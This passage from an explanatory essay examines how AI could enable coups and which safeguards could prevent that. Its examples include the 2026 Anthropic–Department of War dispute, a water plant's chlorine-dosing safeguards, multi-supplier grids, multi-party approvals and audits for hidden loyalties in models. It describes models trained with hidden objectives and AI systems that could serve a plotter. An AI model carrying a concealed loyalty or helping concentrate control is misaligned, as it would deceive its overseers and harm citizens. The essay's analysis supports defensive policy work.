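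Some voting reforms fit the theory closely. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", and Sweden adopted wide male suffrage in 1909, eight years after introducing general conscription. Britain's 1918 reform let servicemen vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

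Military service and the right to vote did not always go together. France gave all men the vote in 1848, decades before it made military service universal, and from 1872 to 1945 it barred soldiers on active duty from voting. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. Military service seems to have strengthened some groups' claims to the vote without guaranteeing success, much as coal strikes did.

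Voting rights also survived the end of mass armies in Britain, which called up its last conscripts in 1960, and in the United States, which ended the draft in 1973. This is good evidence that rights can outlast the military need that helped create them, but it is less reassuring about automated armies, because volunteer soldiers are still citizens who can refuse to fire on other citizens.

### What could hold back an automated force?

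An automated force would still need people to repair, fuel and arm it. Suppose 2% of its working machines break down each day and all its technicians go on strike. About 94% of the machines would work after three days, and about 55% after 30 days. Most coups succeed or fail within days, so the strike would take effect too late to stop one. It could still weaken the new rulers, unless they forced the technicians back to work or had robots that could do the repairs.

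Armies are also cautious about weapons they can't fully trust. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but expect competition between states to make them less cautious, especially in a crisis. Later events give some support to both views. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". A month later the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

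Rival forces, such as other army units, the police or foreign allies, would also have AI, and it might be as good as the plotters'. Davidson and colleagues agree that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. This protection depends on how different the rival systems are. If one company's AI designed most of the army's machines, a single flaw could let an attacker into many of them at once.

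Developers could also train military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. But it may be unclear which orders are unlawful, because a coup often begins with a dispute about what the law is, and a president and a parliament may each accuse the other of breaking it. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same decision. If 100 soldiers each had an independent 10% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all of them would obey is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If 100 robots ran the same model and all made the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would obey is 90%.

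Real soldiers watch one another, so the contrast is less sharp than these figures imply. In Petrograd, nearly all the soldiers obeyed one day and large numbers refused the next. Identical robots could be safer than soldiers if their model reliably refused to take part in a coup, because a plotter could not look for a more willing unit. Much therefore depends on who decides what the model will refuse.

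### A supplier refuses

In 2026 that question led to a legal dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

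On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. Without proper oversight, he added, such weapons could not be trusted to show "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day".

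The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that no military contractor could do business with it. But the formal letter that followed covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

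The department said it had no interest in either of the prohibited uses, so the dispute was largely about who should set the limits. A promise to obey the law did not resolve the disagreement over mass surveillance. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life.

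Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion and the dissent.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
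| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The label was unlawful | The label stands, by two votes to one |

The courts also emphasised different parts of a supplier's power. The district court found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, so its two restrictions were only written terms. A soldier can refuse a particular order when it comes, whereas Anthropic had refused a whole category of orders in advance and might never have known if the department broke the agreement. The appeals court reasoned that the department would need new versions of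 Claude and that Anthropic's training would shape how each one behaved. The judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from getting AI on the terms it wanted. Hegseth had told the company that there were many other vendors, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. By September the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the bargaining model, a supplier has little leverage if the customer can get nearly the same service elsewhere. Anthropic was in much the same position as General Xu,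 who refused alone and whose superiors could replace him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

It is also debatable whether a supplier should have such a veto. When thousands of conscripts refuse to shoot, a broad group of citizens is limiting the government's power, whereas a company's refusal is the decision of a few unelected executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that an army can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court's majority likewise held that the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor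 that is open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

This warning is relevant to the fear of AI-enabled coups. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contract terms would restrain governments, because a government can't rewrite them alone. The dispute shows that a government can still change suppliers, and a lasting penalty for the supplier that refused would make others less likely to refuse. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former US officials from both parties supported the request, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably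 agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

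## Which safeguards let people take back control of a plant or grid?

People can take back control of a plant or grid if conventional equipment can take over from the AI system and somebody still knows how to run it. The US Department of Defense had months to replace Anthropic's models, but a water company whose AI system is putting too much chlorine into the supply may have only an hour or two. Official guidance describes sensible safeguards for such a failure, but many rely on a person noticing the problem, and people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work.

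### A water plant with an AI system

In December 2025, CISA and its American and foreign partners published guidance with four principles. Owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, decide whether a particular plant needs AI at all, assign clear responsibilities and test the system, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA's worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where a mistake might lead a company to replace a generator part too early. Active control is a harder test. Suppose a plant cleans river water for a town and adds chlorine to kill germs. The water then sits in a tank for a few hours before it flows to homes. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink. The right dose changes because mud and rotting leaves use up chlorine, and rain washes more of them into the river. An AI system predicts the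 dose from the water's flow, temperature and cloudiness, and sets the speed of the chlorine pump. Its target is 1 milligram of chlorine per litre in the water that leaves the tank.

A conventional controller can do this job too. It adds chlorine in proportion to the flow and corrects the dose when a chlorine sensor reads too high or too low. CISA advises owners to check whether an established method is good enough before they choose AI. The guidance, which the US National Security Agency co-wrote, also tells them to use AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). If the company installs the AI system, it should keep the old controller connected so the plant can fall back on it.

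### What each measure would catch

CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which a plant stops using AI and returns to conventional automation or manual work. The water company might have the old controller take over whenever the chlorine reading stays outside a range of 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre for ten minutes. This would catch a model that had become inaccurate because the town began drawing water from a second river.

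However, the threshold would miss a dirty sensor, because it relies on the same sensor as the AI system. If the sensor shows only a third of the true level, the AI system raises the dose until the reading returns to 1 milligram, when the water really contains 3. Switching to the old controller would not help, because it would make the same mistake. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, and even against their own senses. A worker with a test kit would find this error in minutes, and a fixed limit on the pump's speed might prevent it.

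CISA also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing access to the plant's network. An intruder who broke into the supplier's cloud could then read the plant's data but couldn't reach the chlorine pump. The AI system couldn't reach the pump either, so it could only recommend doses for a person to enter. A company that wants the AI system to control the pump directly has to let commands in from outside or install the model inside the plant's network, where one-way data flow no longer separates a faulty model from the pump.

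Logs help people establish what happened after an incident. CISA wants them to record the AI system's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. A case at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows why this matters. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had remotely raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator had seen the cursor moving on his screen and quickly reversed the change. Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably caused it by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence that hackers can poison a town or that an alert operator can stop them, though people still cite it as proof of both.

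Contracts can give the owner some protection from the supplier, which may be able to change or switch off the system after selling it. CISA's list of terms to negotiate includes:

- details of every AI feature in the product and where the supplier hosts the models
- a warning whenever the supplier finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly
- the ability to work on site or without a constant internet connection
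- conditions for turning AI features off, with the operator in control of the switch

The right to turn off an AI does little good if the plant's pumps can't run without it, so the company should test turning the AI off before a shutdown is needed.

CISA is most emphatic about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They can produce plausible but false information, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An operator at the water plant could reasonably ask a chatbot to find a page in the pump manual, but should not let it decide whether the water is safe to send out after an alarm. Language models have improved a great deal since CISA gave this warning, but a safety engineer can't tell from a higher average score how often a model will fail in one particular plant, or how badly.

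| Measure | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for reverting to the old controller | A model that no longer suits the water | A faulty sensor that the threshold also relies on |
| Second sensor or hand test | The faulty sensor | An error that does its harm between hand tests |
| One-way data flow | An intruder in the supplier's cloud | Bad advice that an operator accepts |
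| Separate log for the AI system | Who or what changed the dose | Harm that occurs before anyone reads the log |
| Operator's right to disable the AI | A bad update, once someone notices it | A bad update that nobody notices |

These measures return control to whoever runs the plant, so none of them would stop an official from using it to punish a protest. CISA and its partners also cannot enforce the measures, and they state that everything in the guidance is voluntary.

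### Europe's binding rules

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as a safety component in the water supply, to design it so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, a company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

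The water company does not have to comply yet. EU legislators adopted the final text of an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Safety components in products already covered by EU product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to allow technical standards to be ready before enforcement begins, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

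The delay could matter for much longer than 16 months. If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties begin, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A private water company that installs its AI system in the autumn of 2027 might therefore run it outside these rules for a decade or more.

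The company would also have to work out whether its system counts as a safety component, which usually depends on whether a failure would endanger people. The chlorine system probably counts, because germs could survive if it failed, but a system that schedules the pumps for when electricity is cheapest probably doesn't.

A button that stops the AI needs careful design in a plant that has to keep running. If pressing it also stops the chlorine pump at a waterworks, the town gets untreated water. To leave the plant in a safe state, the button must hand control to the old controller without a gap in dosing, so the company has to keep that controller working.

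Article 27 shows how much these rules focus on safety. It requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights, but it exempts systems in critical infrastructure. A public water company would have to show that somebody could override its AI system, but Article 27 would not require it to consider whose water an official might use the system to cut off.

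### Guidance and gaps in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in infrastructure. It has binding national cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid but not for water systems. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two water industry groups challenged it in court.

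NIST has started work on guidance for AI in all kinds of critical infrastructure. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in *Concept Note* and invited companies, regulators and researchers to contribute. The guidance will address the need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output, and graceful degradation, where a system that runs into trouble loses its functions gradually and alerts its human supervisors. It will add to NIST's voluntary AI risk framework. In October 2026 the US National Academies held a workshop on similar questions, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*.

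The electricity grid does have binding cybersecurity rules, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Nearly all of them predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it, according to a post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry. One standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to track changes to the configuration of important systems. But *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier can update a model so that an AI tool behaves differently while the recorded configuration stays the same, so the utility's change process may never detect the update. At the water plant, a similar update could change the dose after a storm without anyone approving it.

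The rules also protect some equipment much better than the rest. The CIP standards sort systems by how much harm their failure could do to the grid, and apply the strictest requirements to those with medium or high impact. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology behind the grid now falls outside those two groups, partly because so much new generation comes from smaller solar, wind and battery sites. An attacker could do serious damage by hitting many small sites at once. In March, the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), published a rule approving CIP-003-11, a new standard that strengthens protection for low-impact systems. NERC still sees gaps and wants utilities to require a second proof of identity, besides a password, from anyone who connects remotely. This would protect an AI system's controls as well as a conventional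 system's, but it would do nothing about a model that makes bad decisions by itself.

Much of NERC's recent work on AI concerns data centres as users of electricity. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal in November on the reliability of these "computational loads". Such rules cover how a data centre draws power and don't determine whether an AI system may run a substation.

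In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission decided to require utilities to report their AI use every six months, one of the first such rules in the country, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The utilities use AI for inspecting facilities, modelling outages and customer service, according to King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). None of these uses gives AI direct control of the grid. But the regulators see a risk in a "growing dependency", according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026), and regular reports could show them when a utility moves from using AI for advice to using it for active control.

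### Do operators notice mistakes?

European law and CISA's guidance both rely on human oversight, so it matters how well people do it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested 24 people on a simulated flying task. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well, so the poor detection came from combining constant reliability with other work.

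AI systems in industry are likely to create those conditions. The Yokkaichi system ran through its long trial without a manual takeover, and companies buy such systems partly so that operators can do other work. The participants in the experiment were not trained plant operators, and they saw far more failures in a few hours than an operator might see in a year. Training should help real operators, but the rarity of failures probably makes their job harder.

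Alarms can direct an operator's attention only if he believes them. CISA tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the water plant has one dosing fault in every 1,000 hours, and a detector catches 95% of faults but gives a false alarm in 2% of normal hours. In 1,000 hours it will raise, on average, about 20 false alarms and just under one real one. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 95% of the time, but he will also ignore the alarm for a real fault that makes the water unsafe.

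Even attentive operators can misread a situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators thought the system held too much water and cut the flow, and part of the reactor core melted. This is a good reason to let operators switch freely from AI to conventional control but make it harder for them to turn off a safety system.

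In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. He wrote mainly about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, where nobody may ever learn that a decision was wrong. Oversight should work better at a water company, which can measure the chlorine in its water. But his second point still applies there, because a company that can blame the operator for every missed error has less reason to improve the AI system.

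### Keeping the skills to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate routine work and leave emergencies to people, even though people learn to handle emergencies by doing routine work. In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

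Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. Operators at the water plant would probably remember how to adjust the chlorine pump long after they had forgotten how much chlorine river water needs after a storm.

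A study of doctors suggests that AI can weaken skills within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Still, each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations, so one might have expected their skills to last longer.

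Training can restore some of the vigilance and skill that operators lose to automation. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They let some participants see the aid fail during training, and this group later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank (2014) taught people to start up a simulated wastewater plant and found that refresher sessions helped them retain the skill. Both studies used simulators over short periods, so they don't show how often a working operator needs to practise.

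Regular practice need not take up many shifts. If the water plant has 12 operators who work alone in three shifts a day, and each runs the dosing without AI for one shift every three months, that makes 48 of the year's 1,095 shifts, or about 4%. The plant would lose the benefit of AI in those shifts but would find out whether its operators can still run the dosing and whether its old controller still works. Practice would also limit the supplier's leverage, as in the bargaining model.

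In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they had people who knew how to use them. If either had been missing, the companies would have had to repair their computers first.

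### When there is no time to decide

Whether a person can step in depends on how fast the process moves. At the water plant, the tank provides time. Let V be the volume of the tank, Q the flow through it per hour and C the normal chlorine level. If a fault suddenly raises the chlorine in the incoming water to d, and the tank mixes well, the time until the outgoing water reaches a limit L is:

t = (V ÷ Q) × ln((d − C) ÷ (d − L))

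Suppose the tank holds 4,000 cubic metres and 1,000 flow through it each hour. The normal level is 1 milligram per litre and the limit is 4. If the AI system raises the incoming level to 10, staff have about 1.6 hours to react. If it raises the level to 5, they have about 5.5 hours. A tank twice as large would double both times, so the company can give staff longer to react without changing the software.

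An electricity grid has far less slack, because supply and demand must match almost exactly at every moment. In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious alert after data centres and similar customers had suddenly stopped drawing power, in some cases removing more than 1,000 megawatts of demand within seconds. NERC warned that this can happen faster than operators can respond (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). When events move that fast, people can control the response only by setting limits for the automatic equipment beforehand.

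Many fast failures begin slowly. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour, during which three major power lines sagged into trees and shut down. American and Canadian investigators later concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout. Shortly after four o'clock another line failed, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread to much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting some 50 million people. The operators could have intervened effectively during the first two hours, but not during the last seven minutes. An AI system that spotted the failing lines early might have helped them more than a rule requiring them to approve its every action.

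People also take back control after a grid collapses. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal failed within about half a minute of the first large loss of generation. Engineers took until about 4 a.m. the next day to restore the whole Spanish transmission network. They had to start some power stations without outside electricity, reconnect the country region by region, and balance supply and demand at each step. Few operators ever do this outside a simulator, and an AI system trained only on data from normal days would have had no practice at it.

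## Which safeguards would stop control from gathering in a few hands?

Control would be less likely to gather in a few hands if no single supplier, official or owner could run critical AI systems alone. Measures that keep a plant safe don't stop one party from having that control, because the operator of a grid that works perfectly can still cut off a district that has protested. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly argues that an AI system that serves someone staging a coup is catastrophic even if it works exactly as its makers intended.

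A supplier's power to switch an AI system off, a leader's power to direct it and an owner's legal title to it each need a different safeguard. Most of these safeguards are still proposals.

### One supplier or three

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that one dishonest developer could not control most of an army's machines. A grid operator could do the same to limit any one supplier's leverage.

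Suppose an operator saves $60 million a year by replacing its older software with AI that decides which power stations run and where their electricity flows. One supplier provides this service for the whole region for $10 million a year. If that supplier cut the operator off, training and testing a replacement would take two years, and the operator would lose $120 million in savings.

Alternatively, three suppliers could run a third of the region each, for $6 million each or $18 million in total. If one withdrew, the other two would already know the grid and could take over its third within six months. The operator would lose a third of the savings for half a year, or $10 million. In the bargaining model, the most a supplier could demand falls from $120 million to $10 million.

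The extra suppliers cost $8 million a year, however. Let p be the chance that any one supplier cuts the operator off in a given year. Leaving aside the fees it would stop paying, the operator's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars is:

- with one supplier, 10 + 120p
- with three suppliers, 18 + 3 × 10p

Using three suppliers is cheaper only if p, the probability of a cut-off, is more than about 9%. An operator that thinks the probability is lower will expect to save money by relying on one supplier, even if the region's residents would each pay a few dollars to avoid the risk. A regulator would therefore probably have to require several suppliers and let the operator pass the cost on to customers.

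A government may also order a model to be cut off. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, which was promoting a bill to require a shutdown switch in advanced AI, the US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. Using three American suppliers would give an operator little protection against an order that covered all of them.

More suppliers also give intruders more ways in. Suppose intruders have a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one supplier's update system, independently of the others. The table adds a third arrangement, in which all three systems calculate every command for the whole region and the equipment acts only when at least two agree. This costs $30 million in fees and, say, $5 million for the equipment that compares the commands.

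| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Chance that intruders control part or all of the grid | Chance that they control all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $10 million | 2% | 2% |
| Three suppliers, a third of the region each | $18 million | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Three suppliers, two of which must agree | $35 million | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Dividing the region helps only if the grid can survive the loss of a third of it. If the failure of one part would shut down the rest, as in the North American blackout of 2003, the operator with three suppliers faces a 5.9% chance of a total blackout instead of 2%. The two-out-of-three vote avoids this problem but costs nearly twice as much.

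Both arrangements fail if the suppliers aren't really independent. Three companies may sell different products that all rely on the same model, and a flaw or a hidden loyalty in that model would affect the whole grid. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends using different AI developers as well as different contractors.

### Who has to approve an order?

Two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their keys together to launch an American Minuteman missile. This rule stops a rogue officer, but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Requiring several people to approve an order limits only the people whose orders need approval, so a rule against coups has to apply to the most senior leaders.

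*AI-Enabled Coups* describes two ways to spread control over military AI. Each junior officer could command a small group of machines, so a general would have to persuade human subordinates before using a large force. Alternatively, a large force could operate as a single unit but accept orders only after several officials had approved them. Bigger changes of objective would require more approvals, and a court might also have a veto.

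Requiring more approvals blocks more unlawful orders, but also more lawful ones. Suppose five people vote independently on any order to use military robots inside the country, and each has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful one. An unlawful order has about a 0.03% chance of passing if all five must agree, but nearly a 6% chance if three are enough. If each person has a 95% chance of approving a lawful order, only 77% of lawful orders get all five votes, while almost all get at least three.

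A plotter would try to make the five votes less independent. A president who appoints all the approvers and can dismiss them overnight can keep replacing those who refuse until everyone agrees. China's leaders replaced General Xu when he refused to march on Beijing. Some approvers would therefore have to be people the president cannot remove, such as judges or members of the opposition.

Electricity grid operators can't wait for several people to approve a decision when they have only seconds to reduce demand. But several parties could decide in advance which districts lose power first in a shortage, and the equipment could reject any change that only one person had approved. An official who wanted to punish a district would then need accomplices. If the rules let him act alone in an emergency, he might declare one instead, so emergency powers would need to expire quickly and their use would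 need to be recorded.

In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and Forethought points out that the government could withdraw it at any time. The HALO Act, a bill described in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), would put limits on AI-assisted lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance into law. It would also require a clear chain of command, which helps to establish who gave an order but does not by itself require anyone else to agree to it. Such limits may be easier to enact through the defence bill, because Congress has to pass one every year. The bill for 2026 already included provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

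### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law.

"Law-following AI" proposes training government systems to obey the law rather than just their instructions. It is hard to know what a robot trained this way would have done if sent to the National Assembly in Seoul when President Yoon declared martial law, because it would have had to interpret the constitution by itself. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a national emergency, and requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands this. The troops arrived before the Assembly had voted, and the Constitutional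 Court didn't remove Yoon from office until April 2025.

*AI-Enabled Coups* considers three ways to handle unclear law and finds dangers in all of them:

- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. This would give the writers power over everything they left vague.
- It could predict how a court or committee would decide. If every machine deferred to that committee, however, its members could stage a coup. A supreme court that claimed all power for itself today would find few soldiers to support it.
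- It could read the text and judge for itself, but it might then act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

It firmly recommends only testing models beforehand on a huge number of strange and disputed cases. More tentatively, it suggests a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any revolt. Compliance with this rule would be easier to check than obedience to the law in general. But the rule might not stop robots from blocking the entrance to a parliament, since they could do that without firing.

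Requiring AI systems to obey the law gives no protection against a law that helps a dictator. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. A machine that obeyed every enacted law would also have obeyed the laws his cabinet made. Developers could add a rule against helping anyone to undermine the constitution, but somebody would still have to define what counts as undermining it.

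Governments could require AI systems to follow the law by refusing to buy any that don't. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude, and a law-following model would formally meet that demand. The department would probably still object if the model's output, rather than the department's lawyers, determined what was lawful.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

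A model that passes every test of obedience to the law may still secretly serve someone else. Auditors can look for such a loyalty, but an experiment suggests they need to do more than question the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. The researchers had planted a fairly harmless goal and weren't trying to defeat the auditors, so a plotter inside an AI company might hide a loyalty better.

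*AI-Enabled Coups* also proposes giving auditors the training code and a history of every change to it. Immediately after training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and store copies in several places. If an army later computes the same fingerprint from the model inside a robot, it knows that nobody has altered the weights since, though the auditors may still have missed something.

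It is unclear who would assess the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that requiring models to pass a government assessment works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. But government assessors would be poor judges of a model secretly loyal to the head of government. Auditors from parties with opposing interests, such as a rival company and a legislature, would be less likely to all miss the same problem.

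The White House's SI Force is requiring leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor who checks whether a model will help build weapons won't necessarily check whether it is loyal to the company's chief executive.

### Can a legislature oversee a government that runs on AI?

Legislators need to know what a government's AI systems are doing before they can object, and suppliers often can't tell them. Many government contracts forbid suppliers to keep any data, and much military and intelligence work is secret. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as official federal records. Because no committee could read millions of entries, other AI systems would flag suspicious ones to a court or congressional committee. Officials who saw abuses in secret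 programmes could legally report them to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would get more capacity to inspect such programmes.

Forethought also suggests bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. In the 1980s, the office's staff visited machine shops to study numerical control.

AI systems may be easier to oversee than officials in one respect, because they can record their reasoning and actions automatically. But the government keeps the logs, and it could withhold them or switch logging off. Oversight also requires legislators who are willing to investigate, and a majority from the president's own party may prefer not to. Forethought sees better prospects when the opposition controls Congress, as the Democrats will from January 2027. Even then, Congress can usually end a programme only by passing a law, which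 the president can veto.

### Owning the systems, or a share of the income

Competition policy tries to give customers more suppliers to choose from. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. The breakup gave the oil business more managers, but the owners were at first the same because Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all the new companies. John D. Rockefeller grew richer as those shares rose.

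Making it easier to change suppliers may be a less drastic safeguard. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival. But a plant that moves its data still has to train and test a new model, so the law speeds up only part of the switch. In the United States, senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar tried again in June 2026 to pass a bill on competition between online platforms, and industry groups again opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

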